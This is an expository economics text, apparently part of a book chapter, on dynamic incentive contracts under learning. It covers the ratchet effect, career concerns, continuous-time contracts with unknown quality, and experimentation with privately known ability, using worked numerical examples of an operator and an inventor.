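Suppose the inventor has found his material and the investor buys a machine to produce it. She hires an operator, and both think the machine is as likely to be easy to run as hard. Each quarter he works or shirks, and output is high or low. The chance of high output is as follows:

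| | Easy job | Hard job |
|---|---|---|
| He works | 75% | 50% |
| He shirks | 50% | 25% |

These chances and the operator's preferences come from a numerical example by Bhaskar and Mailath. The operator dislikes risk. A quarterly wage of w, in units of £10,000, gives him utility 10 ln w, and working lowers his utility by 2. He could earn £10,000 a quarter elsewhere without effort, which would give him a utility of zero. Unlike the inventor, he has no limited liability, so the investor offers him only just enough to accept.

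If the job lasts one quarter, he works if the utility from his pay is at least 8 units higher after high output than after low, because working raises the chance of high output by 25 percentage points on either kind of job. The cheapest contract that he will accept and that gets him to work pays £16,500 for high output and £7,400 for low, an average of £13,080. If she could see him work, a flat £12,200 would be enough. The extra £880 compensates him for the risk in his pay.

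### What he gains by shirking once

Suppose the job lasts two quarters and the operator works in the first. If first-quarter output is high, the investor raises her probability that the job is easy to 60 per cent, and for the second quarter she offers £16,200 for high output and £7,300 for low. If first-quarter output is low, her probability falls to 33 per cent and she offers £17,000 and £7,700. His second-quarter pay for the same output is therefore about 5 per cent lower after a good first quarter than after a bad one.

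This doesn't hurt an operator who has worked. After a good quarter he also expects high output more often, so either contract is worth exactly as much to him as his outside job. But an operator who has shirked can do better than his outside job.

Bhaskar and Mailath use two lemmas to explain why. The first, described earlier, is that shirking leaves the principal, on average, more pessimistic about the task than the agent. In this example, the operator puts the probability of an easy job at 67 per cent after high output and 40 per cent after low output, both about 6.7 percentage points above the principal's estimates.

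The second lemma says that this optimism earns him an information rent. Let π be his belief that the job is easy and μ hers. She sets the terms so that someone with belief μ would only just accept them, but he expects high output more often. If he works in the second quarter, his surplus is

$$(\pi-\mu)\,(0.75-0.50)\,(u_H-u_L)=\frac{1}{15}\times\frac14\times 8\approx 0.13,$$

where u_H and u_L are his utilities from the pay for high and low output. The surplus is worth about as much to him as a 1.3 per cent rise in pay.

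In other examples, some results would leave a shirker more pessimistic than the principal. He would then find her next offer too low and leave for his outside job. Because he can accept the good offers and refuse the bad ones, shirking still increases his expected future payoff.

The one-quarter contract therefore fails at the start of a two-quarter job. It made working and shirking equally attractive, and shirking now brings an extra 0.13 in utility. To get the operator to work, the investor has to widen the utility gap from 8 to 4 × (2 + 0.13) ≈ 8.5, by paying £16,800 for high output and £7,200 for low. The average wage rises by £120 to £13,200, but the increase only compensates the operator for the extra risk, so he still earns no surplus if he works.

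### Why the bonus grows with the length of the job

One might expect this problem to level off as jobs get longer, since both sides gradually learn how hard the job is. If every later contract were the cheap one-quarter kind, shirking in the first quarter would earn the operator 0.13 in the second quarter, about 0.125 in the third and smaller amounts later. For a symmetric case with two possible results, Bhaskar and Mailath prove that the sum of such gains stays below a fixed limit however long the job lasts. Their proof covers only cases where effort on an easy job nearly always succeeds, but they expect the result to hold more widely.

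But the investor can't keep the later contracts cheap. In a three-quarter job, she already needs a larger bonus in the second quarter to prevent shirking then. That larger bonus is worth more to an optimist, so it also increases the gain from shirking in the first quarter, and she has to raise the first bonus again.

The numbers in the example make it possible to follow this feedback exactly. Let t be the number of quarters left, including the present one, and let ξ be the fraction of a difference in beliefs that one quarter's output is expected to remove. At even odds, ξ is 1/15. The gain from shirking now is W = 2(t − 1)ξ, and the total surplus of an operator with belief π is

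$$(\pi-\mu)\big[\,2+2(t-1)\xi\,\big]+2(t-1)(1-\xi)(\pi-\mu)=2t\,(\pi-\mu).$$

The first term is his surplus this quarter, which the larger bonus increases. The second is his surplus in later quarters, which learning reduces. The two terms containing ξ cancel, so each extra quarter adds the same amount to his surplus.

The next table gives the contract the investor needs in the first quarter of jobs of different lengths, if she wants him to work in every quarter:

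| Quarters in the job | Gain from shirking in the first | Pay for high output | Pay for low output | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | £16,500 | £7,400 | £13,080 |
| 2 | 0.13 | £16,800 | £7,200 | £13,200 |
| 3 | 0.27 | £17,200 | £6,900 | £13,320 |
| 10 | 1.20 | £19,700 | £5,500 | £14,390 |
| 20 | 2.53 | £24,100 | £3,900 | £16,540 |
| 40 | 5.20 | £36,000 | £2,000 | £23,240 |

If the operator does not discount the future, his first-quarter pay in a ten-year job has to be eighteen times as high after a good result as after a bad one. If he instead weights each quarter at 98 per cent of the one before, a job with no end needs the same first-quarter contract as a fifty-quarter job without discounting.

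Bhaskar and Mailath prove that, in general, the gain from shirking is at least proportional to the time remaining after the current period. In their numerical examples, the gain can be well above this lower bound. The average wage also grows at least in proportion to the time remaining, and with logarithmic utility, as here, it eventually grows exponentially.

The proof requires a restriction on the probabilities of the possible results. Output is best when the agent works on an easy job and worst when he shirks on a hard one. If he works on a hard job or shirks on an easy one, the probabilities must be weighted averages of those in the best and worst cases. An easier job must therefore change output in the same way as more effort does. With only two possible results, this follows from the earlier condition that good news about the job is also good news about effort, but with three or more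 it is an additional restriction. Without it, Bhaskar and Mailath can show that the gain rises with the length of the job, up to some length, for a particular square-root utility function, but they have no useful lower bound on the gain.

### When she stops asking for effort

The investor could instead pay a flat £10,000 and let the operator shirk. In the example, high output is worth £12,920 more to her than low output, so effort adds £3,230 a quarter on average. If she considers only the present quarter, she should ask for effort when the average wage is below £13,230. A job lasting one quarter always meets this condition, but at even odds, the first quarter of a job lasting three quarters does not if she will ask for effort in both later quarters.

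An investor who looks further ahead may also want effort because effort tells her more about the machine. But she learns less as the truth becomes clearer, while the cost of always inducing effort keeps growing. Bhaskar and Mailath therefore prove that, unless the difficulty is already certain, always inducing effort is not optimal in a long enough relationship. For a job of any fixed length, though, it can be optimal if both sides start out nearly certain.

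Working out when she should ask for effort is much harder. Bhaskar and Mailath simplify the problem by assuming a series of managers who each care only about their own quarter. Effort need not come only under the later managers. A flat wage pays an optimist no more than anyone else, so a long spell without effort removes most of the gain from an early shirk. The first manager can then profitably ask for effort again.

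If the managers start with a 65 per cent belief that the job is easy, the first one asks for effort in jobs of one, two and four quarters, but not in jobs of three or five. With three quarters to go, she expects both successors to ask for effort whatever happens. To get effort herself, she would have to pay an average wage of £13,238, just over the £13,230 limit. With four to go, low output would lead the next manager to offer a flat wage. This makes shirking less attractive, so the necessary wage falls to £13,219. These tiny differences rule out a simple rule based on the length of the job.

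### Why she cannot ask for half effort

The operator could only work or shirk, but in Bhaskar's 2014 paper *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, the agent has a two-period job and can choose any level of effort from zero to a maximum, with each extra unit more burdensome than the last. If the principal can offer only spot contracts and wants positive effort in the second period, she cannot get the agent to choose any level strictly between zero and the maximum in the first.

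Suppose effort e, between 0 and 1, costs the operator 2e² and raises the chance of high output linearly from the shirking figure at e = 0 to the working figure at e = 1. The investor wants e = 1/2 in both quarters. At that level, the operator's marginal cost of effort is 2.

If he does slightly less than half in the first quarter, he ends up more optimistic than she is, and gains about 0.125 in the second quarter for each unit of effort he holds back. To stop him, she has to reward first-quarter effort at a rate of at least 2.125. But at that rate he wants to do more than half, because an extra unit costs him only 2. Overworking would make her too optimistic about the job and her next offer too low, though he can refuse that offer and take his outside job. To stop him from overworking, she has to keep the reward at 2 or below, so no reward prevents both holding back and overworking.

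Maximum effort avoids this difficulty because the operator cannot exceed it. The difficulty would remain even if he were risk-neutral. The investor could then sell him each quarter's output for a fee, but he would shirk to make her lower the next fee. To prevent this, she would have to make his pay vary by more than the value of the output, and he would then overwork. *The ratchet effect* (Bhaskar and Roketskiy, 2023), the published successor to this paper, gives conditions under which she can get him to choose his effort at random, but she still cannot get him to choose any fixed intermediate level.

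The difficulty arises because the operator is always indifferent between staying and leaving. If he privately receives outside offers that vary widely enough, a slightly worse contract makes him only slightly more likely to leave, so intermediate effort becomes possible. Intermediate effort is also possible if the investor or limited liability always keeps his pay well above his outside option and his effort costs rise steeply enough.

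With limited liability, the ratchet effect can reverse. In Bhaskar's example, full effort adds 50 percentage points to the chance of high output on an easy job and 30 on a hard one. The more optimistic the principal is, the more effort she wants and the more the agent earns, so he has a reason to make the job look easy. She asks for an effort of 0.81 in the first period, compared with 0.63 if he ignored the future. If effort adds 40 points on both kinds of job, the usual effect returns and she asks for 0.69 instead of 0.76.

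This bears on the inventor's project, since he has limited liability and his effort achieves nothing if the task is impossible. Yet Bergemann and Hege, and Hörner and Samuelson, find that the prospect of future periods makes such an agent harder to motivate. Bhaskar suggests this may be because their projects end at the first success, so the agent has no later period in which to profit from the good news.

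### When a good reputation outweighs the ratchet

In Holmström's career-concerns model, the worker puts effort into his job because he wants to look talented. His output is the sum of talent, effort and luck, and each year's wage equals the output employers expect from him.

If talent and luck both follow normal distributions with the same spread, employers attribute half of any surprise in a manager's output to talent, so an extra pound of output this year raises his wage next year by 50 pence. If he has one more year to work after this one and does not discount, he works until he would need 50 pence to make up for the effort of producing another pound of output. Employers expect this effort and allow for it when judging his talent, but they would think him less talented if he stopped. In his last year, his output cannot affect a future wage, so he makes no effort. *Corrigendum to “Managerial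 Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some mathematical errors in Holmström's model but does not change its qualitative results.

Good results raise expectations of the machine operator too, but only his own employer cares how well he runs this machine, and she responds by offering him less pay.

Which effect is larger depends on Λ, the value of the agent's outside option if the state is good. With two quarters, the gain from shirking becomes (2 − Λ)/15. The two effects cancel at Λ = 2, when an operator who is known to find the machine easy could earn 22 per cent more elsewhere than one who finds it hard. When Λ is above 2, the investor can reduce the operator's first-quarter bonus.

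In a two-quarter job, she could drop the bonus entirely only if Λ were 32, which would mean earning about 25 times as much elsewhere. But in a forty-quarter job, a pay difference of about 32 per cent would be enough to make him work for a flat wage in the first quarter. A longer job therefore strengthens whichever effect is larger.

Bhaskar and Mailath assume that the outside option rises linearly with the public belief. *Motivation Under Monopsony* (2026) derives a lopsided relationship for employers who face limited competition. Poor performance lowers a worker's future pay by the full fall in his expected output, while good performance raises it only by the share of the gain he can bargain for. In a related setting where workers know their own ability, *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found that competition almost eliminated the ratchet effect, both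 in theory and in an experiment.

### What longer promises would change

The obvious remedy is to promise not to revise the terms. Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer that paid by the piece, had a policy of not changing its piece rates when workers did well. But Bhaskar points out that if the job turns out to be hard, an unrevised rate may leave workers worse off than they would be in jobs elsewhere. The firm must either set a generous rate from the start or bind the workers to stay.

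In the two-quarter example, the investor would have to offer £17,000 and £7,700 in both quarters to keep the operator after a bad start. The total wage bill would average about £27,050, compared with £26,280 if she revised the terms. But if she promised those amounts only for the second quarter, he would accept £15,900 and £7,200 in the first, and the total would fall to about £26,180, or £100 less than with revised terms.

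The promise works because it rewards a good first quarter. High output makes the operator more optimistic, so the fixed second-quarter terms become worth 0.53 more to him than after low output. This is the same extra incentive the investor had to add to his first-quarter pay when she could offer only spot contracts. She still has to provide it but can now spread it over two quarters, which a risk-averse operator prefers. The promise is hard to keep because, after a good first quarter, she could save about £710 by breaking it and revising the terms.

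*Incentives and the Shadow of the Future* (Bhaskar, 2009) compares a contract that binds both sides for two periods with one that they can renegotiate after the first result, before the agent spends his wage. The two contracts lead to the same pay if a shirker becomes more optimistic than the principal after every result, as the operator does. Otherwise, the binding contract has an advantage beyond spreading pay, because the agent cannot walk away.

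Suppose that on an easy job the operator's chance of high output is 90 per cent if he works and 40 per cent if he shirks. On a hard job, the chances are 30 and 25 per cent. If he shirks and output is high, he thinks the job is easy with probability 62 per cent, while the investor thinks the probability is 75 per cent. With spot contracts, he would refuse her next offer. If he had committed to stay, he might have to work on terms meant for someone more confident, and that risk makes shirking less attractive. The same commitment would penalise overwork, so she could also ask for half effort.

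Job rotation requires a more limited commitment. Bhaskar's example is the Tata group, which moves the managers of its tea plantations every three years. If the investor replaced the operator every quarter, no operator could profit later from the investor's mistaken pessimism, and the one-quarter contract would be enough. This would reduce the average wage in the first quarter of a ten-year plan from £23,240 to £13,080, but the investor would have to train a new operator every quarter.

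## Setting incentives when output or progress is visible throughout

When contracts lasted one quarter, the machine operator could hold back effort to get easier terms in the next. If the investor commits to one contract for the whole job, the operator has no later offer to influence. He can still gain by making the machine look worse than it is, because ordinary results will later look good.

### Output as effort plus an unknown constant

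Suppose the investor now watches the value of the machine's output continuously. Prat and Jovanovic (2014), in *Dynamic contracts when the agent’s quality is unknown*, study a contract of this kind that binds both sides permanently. Total output up to date t, written Y_t, follows

$$dY_t=(\eta+a_t)\,dt+\sigma\,dB_t .$$

The operator chooses effort a_t, measured by the output it adds, and B_t is random noise. Neither side knows the constant η, the machine's average output without effort.

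At first both estimate η at m₀, and they hold this estimate as firmly as if they had already watched the machine for n years. After t more years, the estimate is

$$\hat\eta_t=\frac{n\,m_0+Y_t-A_t}{n+t},$$

where A_t is his total effort so far. If n is 2.4 and they start by expecting £50,000 a year, output of £100,000 (net of effort) in the first 1.6 years raises the estimate to £55,000. The longer they watch, the less each new pound of output moves it.

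In this model, output depends on the sum of the operator's effort and the machine's unknown quality. An hour of work adds the same amount to output on a good machine as on a bad one, so bad news about the machine does not make the operator harder to motivate. In the inventor's project, difficulty scaled the effect of effort, so a pessimistic inventor needed a larger share to keep working. With the machine, both sides also learn about its quality while the operator idles, because it still produces something.

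The constant could instead be the operator's own ability. The equations and the best contract stay the same as long as both sides have committed to the contract.

### What a moment of shirking gains him

Suppose the operator secretly withholds £2,400 worth of effort at the start. The investor blames the machine for the shortfall, and her estimate of η is now £1,000 a year below his. If he worked as agreed from then on, the gap would halve after 2.4 years and keep shrinking, but never close.

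He can do better by keeping the gap open. If, after one moment of shirking, he does £1,000 less work a year than they agreed, output matches what she now expects. The gap then stays at £1,000, and he can keep working less for as long as the job lasts. Shirking later gains him less, because withholding £2,400 after 9.6 years opens a gap of only £200.

The contract has to make up for this gain. Let c_t be the cost to him, in utility, of a little more effort at date t. Let γ_t be the amount by which an extra pound of output raises the utility he can expect from the rest of the contract. Where the agent works fully at every date, Prat and Jovanovic's condition is

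$$\gamma_t=c_t+\frac{1}{n+t}\;\mathbb{E}_t\!\int_t^\infty e^{-r(s-t)}\,c_s\,ds .$$

The first term compensates the agent for today's effort. The second offsets all the later effort he could save by shirking today. If everyone knows η, the second term is zero, which leaves the condition in Sannikov's model without learning.

This condition rules out only small deviations. Prat and Jovanovic prove that larger ones also fail if the initial uncertainty, the cost of effort and the agent's risk aversion are small enough. In their main example, an n of 2.4 is about the lowest value their proof allows. Effort there costs the agent 70 pence per pound of output, and both sides discount at a rate of 0.5 a year. Their equations give the following rises in his annual wage, from that date on, for each pound by which output beats expectations:

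| Years into the job | Part that pays for effort | Part that offsets misleading her | Total rise in annual wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29p | 29p | 58p |
| 5 | 31p | 9p | 40p |
| 10 | 31p | 6p | 37p |
| η known | 32p | 0p | 32p |

At the start, half of the incentive serves only to stop him from misleading her. A permanent rise of 58 pence a year is worth £1.16 at this discount rate, so he bears more than the whole risk in output, and she must compensate him for it. The same uncertainty would be less costly if it came from ordinary noise. Prat and Jovanovic compare the contract with one for a machine whose η everyone knows but whose output is just as uncertain, and find that wages vary much less under the second contract.

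### Why learning helps under a long contract and hurts in a job market

In Holmström's model of career concerns, an agent becomes harder to motivate as employers learn about him, whereas Prat and Jovanovic find that he becomes easier to motivate under full commitment. Shirking lowers the estimate of him by the same amount in both cases, but the lower estimate has opposite effects on his pay.

If η is the operator's general ability and he works for fixed wages in a job market, he loses £1,000 a year when employers underestimate η by £1,000. He fears this loss less as employers become surer of his ability.

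Under the long contract, the investor has already agreed how the operator's pay will depend on results. If her estimate is £1,000 too low, his later output exceeds her expectations by £1,000 a year and she rewards him for it. She has to offset this gain, which also fades as she learns. The contract does not reward ability directly, but an abler operator earns more because his results keep exceeding her expectations.

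The contrast applies to a market that rewards reputation, but not to every kind of short contract. If η were a property of this particular machine, an operator on a fixed wage would make no effort. Under the spot contracts with a bonus in *The Curse of Long Horizons*, a pessimistic employer helps the agent, as she does here.

Because each unit of effort costs the same in Prat and Jovanovic's model, the principal asks for full effort or none. If the parties know little about η at first, she may pay a flat wage and ask for no effort until they know more. In the example, where effort costs 70 pence per pound of output, she asks for full effort from the first day. At 85 pence, she would wait about 2.8 years. In the job market, workers do the reverse, exerting full effort at first and none later.

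In Prat and Jovanovic's model, incentives are strongest early, while effort either stays constant or is concentrated late. The average wage falls slightly over time because, with their utility function, a better-paid agent minds effort less, so higher pay today makes him cheaper to motivate. Learning, however, favors higher pay later. If the agent expects to be well paid later, the effort he could save then is worth less to him, so he has less reason to shirk now. Prat and Jovanovic note that wages could rise with other utility functions.

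*Dynamic Incentive Contracts Under Parameter Uncertainty* (Prat and Jovanovic, 2010), an earlier version of the paper, concludes that commitment is worth more when the parties know the agent's quality more precisely. The later version suggests this may be why workers often try several jobs before settling into one.

### When the unknown keeps changing

In Prat and Jovanovic's model, incentives weaken because the parties learn. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Long-Term Contracting with Learning*, find that incentives should weaken even if the parties never become more certain of the project's profitability. In their model, profitability drifts at random, which adds exactly as much uncertainty as learning removes. Extra effort becomes more burdensome the harder the agent works, so the principal can ask for any amount of it, and the agent can save in private.

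A pound of withheld effort lowers the principal's estimate of yearly profit by φ pounds, and the gap then shrinks at rate φ. Let β_t be the agent's reward for each pound by which output beats expectations. His effort is

$$\mu_t=\beta_t-\mathbb{E}_t\!\int_t^\infty \varphi\,e^{-(\varphi+r)(s-t)}\,\beta_s\,\frac{m_s}{m_t}\,ds ,$$

where m_s is the value to him of one more pound at date s. The integral is what he would gain by misleading her. A bonus in the third year increases this gain in the first two years and so weakens his effort in both. A bonus in the first year does no such damage to later effort. The principal therefore promises strong incentives early and weaker ones later.

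He and colleagues solve for the best contract whose incentives depend only on the date. The table applies their formulas to their main example, in which output is very noisy, φ and the discount rate are both 0.5, and time is in years. It gives each number as a percentage of its level when everyone knows the profitability:

| Year | Incentive with commitment | Effort with commitment | Incentive with spot contracts | Effort with spot contracts |
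|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101% | 67% | 102% | 51% |
| 1 | 62% | 41% | 102% | 51% |
| 2 | 38% | 25% | 102% | 51% |
| 5 | 9% | 6% | 102% | 51% |

An employer who can offer only spot contracts ignores the harm her bonus does to effort in earlier years, because those years are over. She keeps paying for a strong incentive and gets about half the usual effort. After paying for the effort and the risk, she keeps less than 1 per cent of what effort would earn her if everyone knew the profitability, compared with 34 per cent if she can commit. But the falling bonus schedule depends on that commitment, since in the second year she would prefer to raise the bonus again.

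Effort and incentives are both higher early on in this contract. In Prat and Jovanovic's model, only incentives are, because the principal wants full effort throughout and needs a smaller reward to get it as time passes.

The principal can do better still by strengthening the incentive after good results and weakening it after bad ones. After good results the agent is richer, so an extra pound means less to him, and a strong bonus then adds less to his gain from misleading her today than it would after bad results. Pay therefore responds more to performance the better he does, much like a stock option. Zhiguo He and colleagues suggest that learning may help explain the use of options in managers' pay. On average, effort still falls over time, and in their simulations it is close to zero after about a hundred months.

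### When the investor can close the business

Both contracts so far last forever. In *Learning, Termination, and Payout Policy in Dynamic Incentive Contracts* (DeMarzo and Sannikov, 2017), the principal can close a business that proves too unprofitable. Unlike the operator, the agent in this model is risk-neutral and has limited liability.

The principal can limit how much the agent gains from her pessimism by closing the firm, because he gains from it only while the firm is open. If a young firm performs poorly, she permanently raises the level of expected profitability below which she will close it. She may therefore later close a firm that started badly, even though she would have kept it open at the same expected profitability if it had started better.

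The young firm is short of money, and payouts come late. Once the firm matures, it pays steady dividends and the threshold for closing it stops moving. When earnings surprise the parties, the mature firm adjusts its financial reserves to match its new prospects, which keeps dividends smooth. The contract aims for full effort throughout, so it uses neither falling effort nor a falling wage.

In DeMarzo and Sannikov's model, unlike in Prat and Jovanovic's contract, it matters whether the unknown is the agent's ability or the firm's prospects. If profitability reflects only the agent's private ability, they find that a simple share of the equity is enough.

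### A project with a visible finishing line

Some projects produce nothing of value until they finish but show measurable progress on the way. Suppose the inventor's battery has to reach a target performance, and he and the investor can both measure how far it has come. Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka (2026), in *Optimal Project Management*, describe its progress X_t by

$$dX_t=a_t\,dt+\sigma\,dZ_t .$$

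The investor cannot see the inventor's effort a_t, and the noise Z_t stands for steps that prove easier or harder than expected. The distance from X to the target is the amount of work both sides expect is left. When X reaches the target, the investor receives b. She can also abandon the project at any time for a salvage value v.

The inventor is now risk-averse, can save and borrow in private, and bears an effort cost of ka²/2. To get effort a from him, she has to pay him ka for each unit of unexpected progress. This exposes him to risk, for which she also has to pay. With θ as his risk aversion, the effort and the risk together cost her as much as visible effort would if k were replaced by

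$$\hat k=k\,(1+k\,\theta\,r\,\sigma^2).$$

The value of the project at progress x, written π(x), then solves

$$r\,\pi(x)=\frac{\pi'(x)^2}{2\hat k}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\pi''(x).$$

The value π(x) equals b at the target and v at the point where she gives up, where its slope is zero. Her best effort is π′(x)/k̂. When v equals k̂σ²/2, the solution is simple, because value rises with the square of the distance from the point where she gives up and effort rises in proportion to that distance.

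Take a prize of £1 million, a salvage value of £200,000, r = 0.1, σ² = 0.4 and k = 0.5, and let the inventor's risk aversion double the cost of effort, so that k̂ = 1. The investor then gives up when four units of work remain:

| Units of work remaining | Value of project | Effort per year | Reward per unit of unexpected progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | £200,000 | 0 | £0 |
| 3 | £250,000 | 0.1 | £50,000 |
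| 2 | £400,000 | 0.2 | £100,000 |
| 1 | £650,000 | 0.3 | £150,000 |
| 0 | £1,000,000 | 0.4 | £200,000 |

Effort and incentives both grow as the target gets closer. The prize arrives only at the end, so speeding up the work is worth most when little of it remains. Until the project stops, effort grows on average at the discount rate. But a run of bad luck can push the project away from the target, and the investor then weakens the incentive.

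If the project starts two units from the target, the inventor has an 85 per cent chance of finishing it. If the principal could see his effort, she would ask for twice as much of it at the start and would not give up until 4.7 units remained, which would raise the chance to 98 per cent. Bonatti and colleagues prove that hidden effort always makes the agent work less at every level of progress, the principal give up sooner, and any project that still succeeds take longer. If the principal can also choose the target, she chooses a less ambitious one.

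### Why this project needs no long promises

The investor can run this project with spot contracts. When two units remain, she pays the inventor £10,000 a year for his effort and another £10,000 for the risk. She adds £100,000 for each unit of progress above what was expected and subtracts the same amount for each unit below. He is always just willing to stay, and she cannot gain by changing the terms.

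She could also pay him a single sum when the project stops, though this sum might be negative after bad results. The date of payment doesn't matter, because he can save and borrow on the same terms as she can.

Spot contracts are enough because shirking does not mislead either side about the project's progress. If an inventor idles for six months, the battery will be further from its target than it should be, but both sides can see how far and agree on what remains. The project therefore meets the conditions under which Fudenberg, Holmstrom and Milgrom found that short contracts do as well as long ones.

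In Bonatti and colleagues' model, a year of effort always brings the same expected progress, and enough effort will eventually reach the target, so bad news means only that more work remains. When a task may be impossible, by contrast, nobody sees any progress before success, each failed month makes further effort look less productive, and the task may never succeed, however much work goes in. The inventor's incentive in this model rises with good news, whereas his share rose as bad news accumulated when he had a single method and hid only whether he worked.

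### Starting again and taking risks

The investor may prefer trying a new approach over abandoning the project. Suppose she can pay a fixed cost to start again at a given distance from the target. She then gives up on an approach sooner than she would give up on the whole project, because starting again is worth more to her than abandoning the project. She decides when to start a new approach, whereas in Wu's search the agent decided this secretly.

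Hidden effort affects the choice to restart in two ways. Restarting saves effort, which is worth more to her when effort is expensive to induce. But the same expense makes the work still needed to reach the target with the new approach less attractive. Bonatti and colleagues find that she restarts too readily when the new approach begins close to the target. She can be too slow when it would leave so much work that it is barely worth its cost.

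These distortions are small in the example. If she can pay £100,000 to start again two units from the target, she does so once 3.14 units remain, compared with 3.05 if she could see his effort. His effort would differ much more between the two cases.

The inventor may also be able to speed up the work by taking risks, such as rushing a test that could destroy the prototype and end the project. Bonatti and colleagues let him secretly choose a risky mode that adds g to the speed of progress and λ to the rate of fatal breakdowns. Paying him for progress makes this mode tempting, so if the investor wants him to be careful, she has to penalise him for a breakdown.

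With g = 2 and λ = 3, as in one of their examples, and the inventor's risk aversion from above, a reward of £150,000 per unit of progress requires a penalty of about £81,000. A breakdown may occur even when he is careful, so she has to compensate him for this risk too. A larger reward for progress requires a larger penalty, which makes effort in the safe mode more expensive to induce.

When the target is far away, the principal lets the agent risk breakdowns and does not penalise them, because the project is not yet worth much and speed matters more. Close to the target, she has more to lose, so she makes him work safely. Bonatti and colleagues show that, under some further assumptions, she switches once, at a fixed level of progress. At that point she cuts his reward for progress and his effort drops suddenly, then both rise again as he approaches the target. If she could see what he did,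 his effort would keep rising until he reached the target.

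## Setting the contract when the agent knows something the principal does not

An inventor usually knows his own skill better than an investor does. If the investor doesn't account for this when she sets the contract, he may choose terms she meant for an inventor with a different level of skill. He may also see a promising result in the laboratory and, unless the contract accounts for that too, hide it for as long as he earns more by doing so.

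Halac and colleagues study an agent who knows whether his ability is high or low, when the principal does not. The task is either easy or impossible, and neither party knows which. The principal cannot see whether the agent works, but she can commit to the whole contract. They first assume no limited liability, so the agent can pay the principal for the right to do the job. In their example, Netflix hires a firm to make its film recommendations 10 per cent more accurate, and the firm knows better than Netflix how well the job suits it.

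Suppose the battery material has a 70 per cent chance of being easy to find, and a year's work costs the inventor £100,000. If the material is easy to find, a year's work has a 20 per cent chance of success when the inventor's ability is low and a 30 per cent chance when it is high. The investor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the inventor's ability is high. The prize is still £1 million, but the inventor now has savings. A pound due next year is worth 80 pence today, and all sums below are discounted to the first year.

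### Why more ability can mean giving up sooner

As before, an owner works as long as his expected success rate, p_tλ, is at least his effort cost, γ. The term p_t is the probability he assigns in year t to the task being easy, and λ is his yearly chance of success if it is.

Ability affects this condition in two ways. At any given belief, an abler inventor gets more from a year's work. But his failures are also stronger evidence that the task is impossible, so his belief falls faster. With the numbers above, the efficient stopping dates are as follows:

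| Yearly chance of success on an easy task | Belief in "easy" after one failed year | Years of work before giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 4 |
| 30% | 62% | 5 |
| 60% | 48% | 3 |
| 90% | 19% | 2 |

The low-ability inventor should therefore try for four years and the high-ability inventor for five. The project is worth £73,300 with the low-ability inventor and £199,800 with the high-ability one.

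### One secret costs the investor nothing

If the investor knew the inventor's ability but could not see his effort, she could sell him the project for exactly what it was worth to him, and he would then work as an owner does.

If the principal could see the agent's effort but did not know his ability, she could pay him £100,000 for each year he worked. She would end the project after four years if he said his ability was low, and after five if he said it was high. He would earn nothing beyond his costs either way, so he would have no reason to lie. Halac and colleagues show that she captures the full value of the project in both cases, which averages £111,200 in this example.

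When the principal can see neither the inventor's effort nor his ability, both methods fail. An inventor paid by the year would collect the money without working. If she offered to sell him the project at a price that depended on his ability, a high-ability inventor would claim low ability and pay £73,300. Even if the sale gave him only four years to succeed, he would gain about £125,000, and she would earn £73,300 from either type of inventor.

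She can do better by making the low-ability terms less attractive to a high-ability inventor. The best pair of offers in this example is:

| | Price he pays at the start | For success in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Years 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms for high ability | £101,400 | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Terms for low ability | £16,800 | £800,000 | £821,400 | £834,800 | Nothing |

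The low-ability inventor breaks even on the terms meant for him and would lose £28,100 on the other set. The high-ability inventor earns an information rent of £98,400 on either set, so a slightly lower price on the terms meant for him would make him strictly prefer them. The investor expects to earn £79,600.

### Working out the low-ability inventor's share

The low-ability inventor's share rises from 80.0 to 82.1 and then 83.5 per cent. After two failed years, he puts the chance that the task is easy at 59.9 per cent. For his expected reward to cover his effort in the last year, his share must therefore be at least 0.1/(0.599 × 0.2), or 83.5 per cent.

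In the earlier years, the share follows the same rule as for an agent who hides only whether he works. It is a weighted average of that year's incentive cost (weight 1 − δ) and the next year's share (weight δ), where δ is the value today of a pound due next year.

His incentive cost, γ/(p_tλ), is 71.4 per cent in the first year and 76.8 per cent in the second. The second-year share is therefore 0.2 × 76.8 + 0.8 × 83.5 = 82.1 per cent, and the first-year share is 0.2 × 71.4 + 0.8 × 82.1 = 80.0 per cent. The share rises until the contract ends because his incentive cost grows with each failure. Without discounting, the share would be 83.5 per cent throughout.

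The investor follows this rule for a different reason here. Limited liability no longer prevents her from recovering the surplus she gives the inventor. She can recover it from a low-ability inventor through the starting price, but not from a high-ability inventor who accepts the same terms.

For example, an extra £10,000 for a first-year success would be worth £1,400 to the low-ability inventor, so the principal could raise the starting price by that much. But a high-ability inventor would value it at £2,100, so his rent would rise by £700. She therefore keeps the low-ability inventor's share as small as she can while still getting him to work.

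The high-ability inventor's share need not rise. In the table he keeps the whole prize, and Halac and colleagues find that many other contracts would work equally well for him.

### Why the low-ability inventor stops too early

A low-ability owner would work for four years, but the investor ends his contract after three. A fourth year would increase the rent she has to leave a high-ability inventor. If λ′ is the high-ability inventor's chance of success, a formula from Halac and colleagues implies that adding year T raises this rent by

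$$\delta^{T-1}\,p_0\,(1-\lambda')^{T-1}\,(\lambda'-\lambda)\,\frac{\gamma}{p_T\lambda}.$$

This is the chance that the task is easy and a high-ability inventor has not yet solved it, multiplied by his extra chance of success that year and by the final share, then discounted. For the fourth year it comes to £11,300. The investor pays it with probability 30 per cent, so dropping that year saves her £3,400 on average. She loses work worth £3,000 with probability 70 per cent, or £2,100 on average, so she drops it. Dropping the third year as well would save £5,500 but lose £6,600, so she keeps the third year.

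In general, Halac and colleagues prove that the high-ability agent works for the efficient length of time, while the low-ability agent never works too long and usually stops too early.

A better pool of inventors can therefore produce fewer successes. If the chance of high ability rises from 30 to 40 per cent, the investor cuts the low-ability contract to two years, and at 50 per cent she stops offering it. The overall chance of success falls from 41 to 38 and then to 29 per cent. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2017) point out in *Clarifications for “Optimal Contracts for Experimentation”* that once the investor stops offering the low-ability contract, a high-ability inventor earns no rent because there are no better terms to claim.

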